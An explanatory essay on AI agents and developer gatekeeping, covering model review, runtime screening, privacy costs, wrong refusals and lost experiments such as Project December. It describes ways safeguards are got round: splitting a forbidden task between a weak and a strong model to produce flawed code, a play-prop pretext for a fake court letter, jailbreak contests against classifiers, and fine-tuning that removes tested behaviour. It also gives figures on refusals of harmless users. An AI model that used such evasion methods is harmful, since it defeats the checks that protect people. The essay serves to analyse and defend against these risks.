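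An agent makes prompting more like programming. The software around the model sends it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and an email account. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to use it, such as an address and a message. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the goal is met or the budget runs out. The person who wrote the goal and chose the tools has written a program, possibly without knowing any programming language.

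An ordinary interpreter, such as Python's, runs a spammer's code the same way it runs a teacher's, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then does some of the reviewing itself, but whether it refuses depends on what it can infer from the request.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this limit in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They used a weak model with few safeguards to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, gave the harder pieces to a stronger model that would have refused the whole task, and had the weak model combine the answers. In one test, the combination succeeded in writing code with a deliberate security flaw 43 percent of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than 3 percent of the time, so a gatekeeper approving each model separately would have missed the danger.

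### Three users of one approved model

Suppose a developer has tested and approved a hosted model, and three people who collect unpaid bills for a living start using it.

Suppose a clerk who only prompts a model asks it for a polite reminder, and then for a letter that looks as if it came from a court. The model will probably write the reminder and refuse the fake court letter, but it might write that too if she says it is a prop for a play. She still has to print and send each letter herself, which limits the harm.

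A programmer builds an agent by connecting a model to an email account and a list of 5,000 debtors, and tells it to keep writing to them until they pay. Every message may be accurate and polite, but someone who receives twenty a day is being harassed. The harm comes from the programmer's instruction and the model's access to email, and it can't be seen in any single message. If his software starts a new conversation for each message, the model has no record of the other nineteen.

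A manager fine-tunes the model on the 2,000 letters that brought in the most money, including some that threaten people with arrest. Afterwards, an innocent request for a reminder may produce a threat. The developer tested and approved the model before fine-tuning changed its weights, so those test results are now weak evidence of how it will behave. A hosted service's checks might catch the problem, but they don't apply if the manager retrains downloaded weights.

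Apple deals with interpreters mostly by keeping them out. An AI developer can block fine-tuning in the same way, and the leading developers already keep customers from retraining their strongest models. A developer could also refuse to let customers connect tools, but it would lose most of its business customers. It can't ban prompts, because the model does nothing without one.

### Checking requests as they run

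The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to predict what a user will ask for. Unlike Apple's reviewers, who check an app before its release, the developer can monitor the model during use and stop it partway through writing, for example, a fake court letter.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives good evidence that this works. Anthropic trained separate models to screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, then tested them with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick Claude. The screening cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a public contest the following month, 339 people tried to beat the system, and four got through all eight levels. Keeping out 95 percent of determined attackers would be a good result for an app store, but four successes are a lot if the subject is nerve gas and the winners publish their method.

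Screening works best when one exchange contains the whole harm, as with a recipe for a weapon. The programmer's agent is harder to catch because the host would have to link thousands of separate conversations, notice that they concern the same people, and know how many messages is too many. The host can count requests from one account, but it can't see what the programmer's software does with the answers. If someone splits a task between two companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence.

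### Privacy, wrong refusals and lost experiments

A host that checks requests has to read them, at least by machine, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Keeping the records creates a further risk. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The order to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

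A host can intrude less on users' privacy by screening automatically and deleting ordinary requests soon afterwards. But it then loses much of its ability to spot patterns over weeks, which it would need to catch the debt collector's agent. Doctorow was right that a machine that runs nearly everything can be kept from running the rest only by monitoring its users, but his comparison with spyware is too harsh for a service that people know runs on someone else's computer.

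Wrong refusals are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a host receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are serious attempts at something dangerous. Its screening catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless ones:

dangerous requests blocked = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless requests blocked ≈ 0.0005 × 100,000,000 = 50,000

About 98 percent of the people the system blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it makes very few mistakes. The 0.05 percent error rate is plausible because Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its newer system wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, while adding about 1 percent to the computation. Its 2025 system had raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 24 percent more computation.

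Those systems covered a narrow subject that few customers ask about. Broader safeguards, such as Fable's limits on security work, hinder a larger number of honest users. A second, slower check on blocked requests would help many of them, but it would also involve reading what they wrote more closely.

Of the harms of gatekeeping, lost experiments are the hardest to measure. Replit says its iPhone app fell from first to third among free developer tools partly because it couldn't publish updates, but we can infer little from that about what its users would have made. Project December, an older case from AI, is a better example. The game designer Jason Rohrer built it in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3 to let people design their own chatbots. One man used it to talk with a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the chatbots and monitor the conversations. He refused, partly because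 he considered them private, and OpenAI ended his access in September 2021, about fifteen months before it released ChatGPT.

OpenAI's worry about Project December was reasonable, since a chatbot that imitates the dead could harm someone who is grieving. But Rohrer had found something people wanted before OpenAI was ready to allow it, much as VisiCalc's developers did on a computer whose maker didn't have to approve software. He moved his project to other companies' models. Experimenters have better alternatives now. They can download a model a few months behind the best hosted ones, which is usually good enough for a new kind of chatbot or game.
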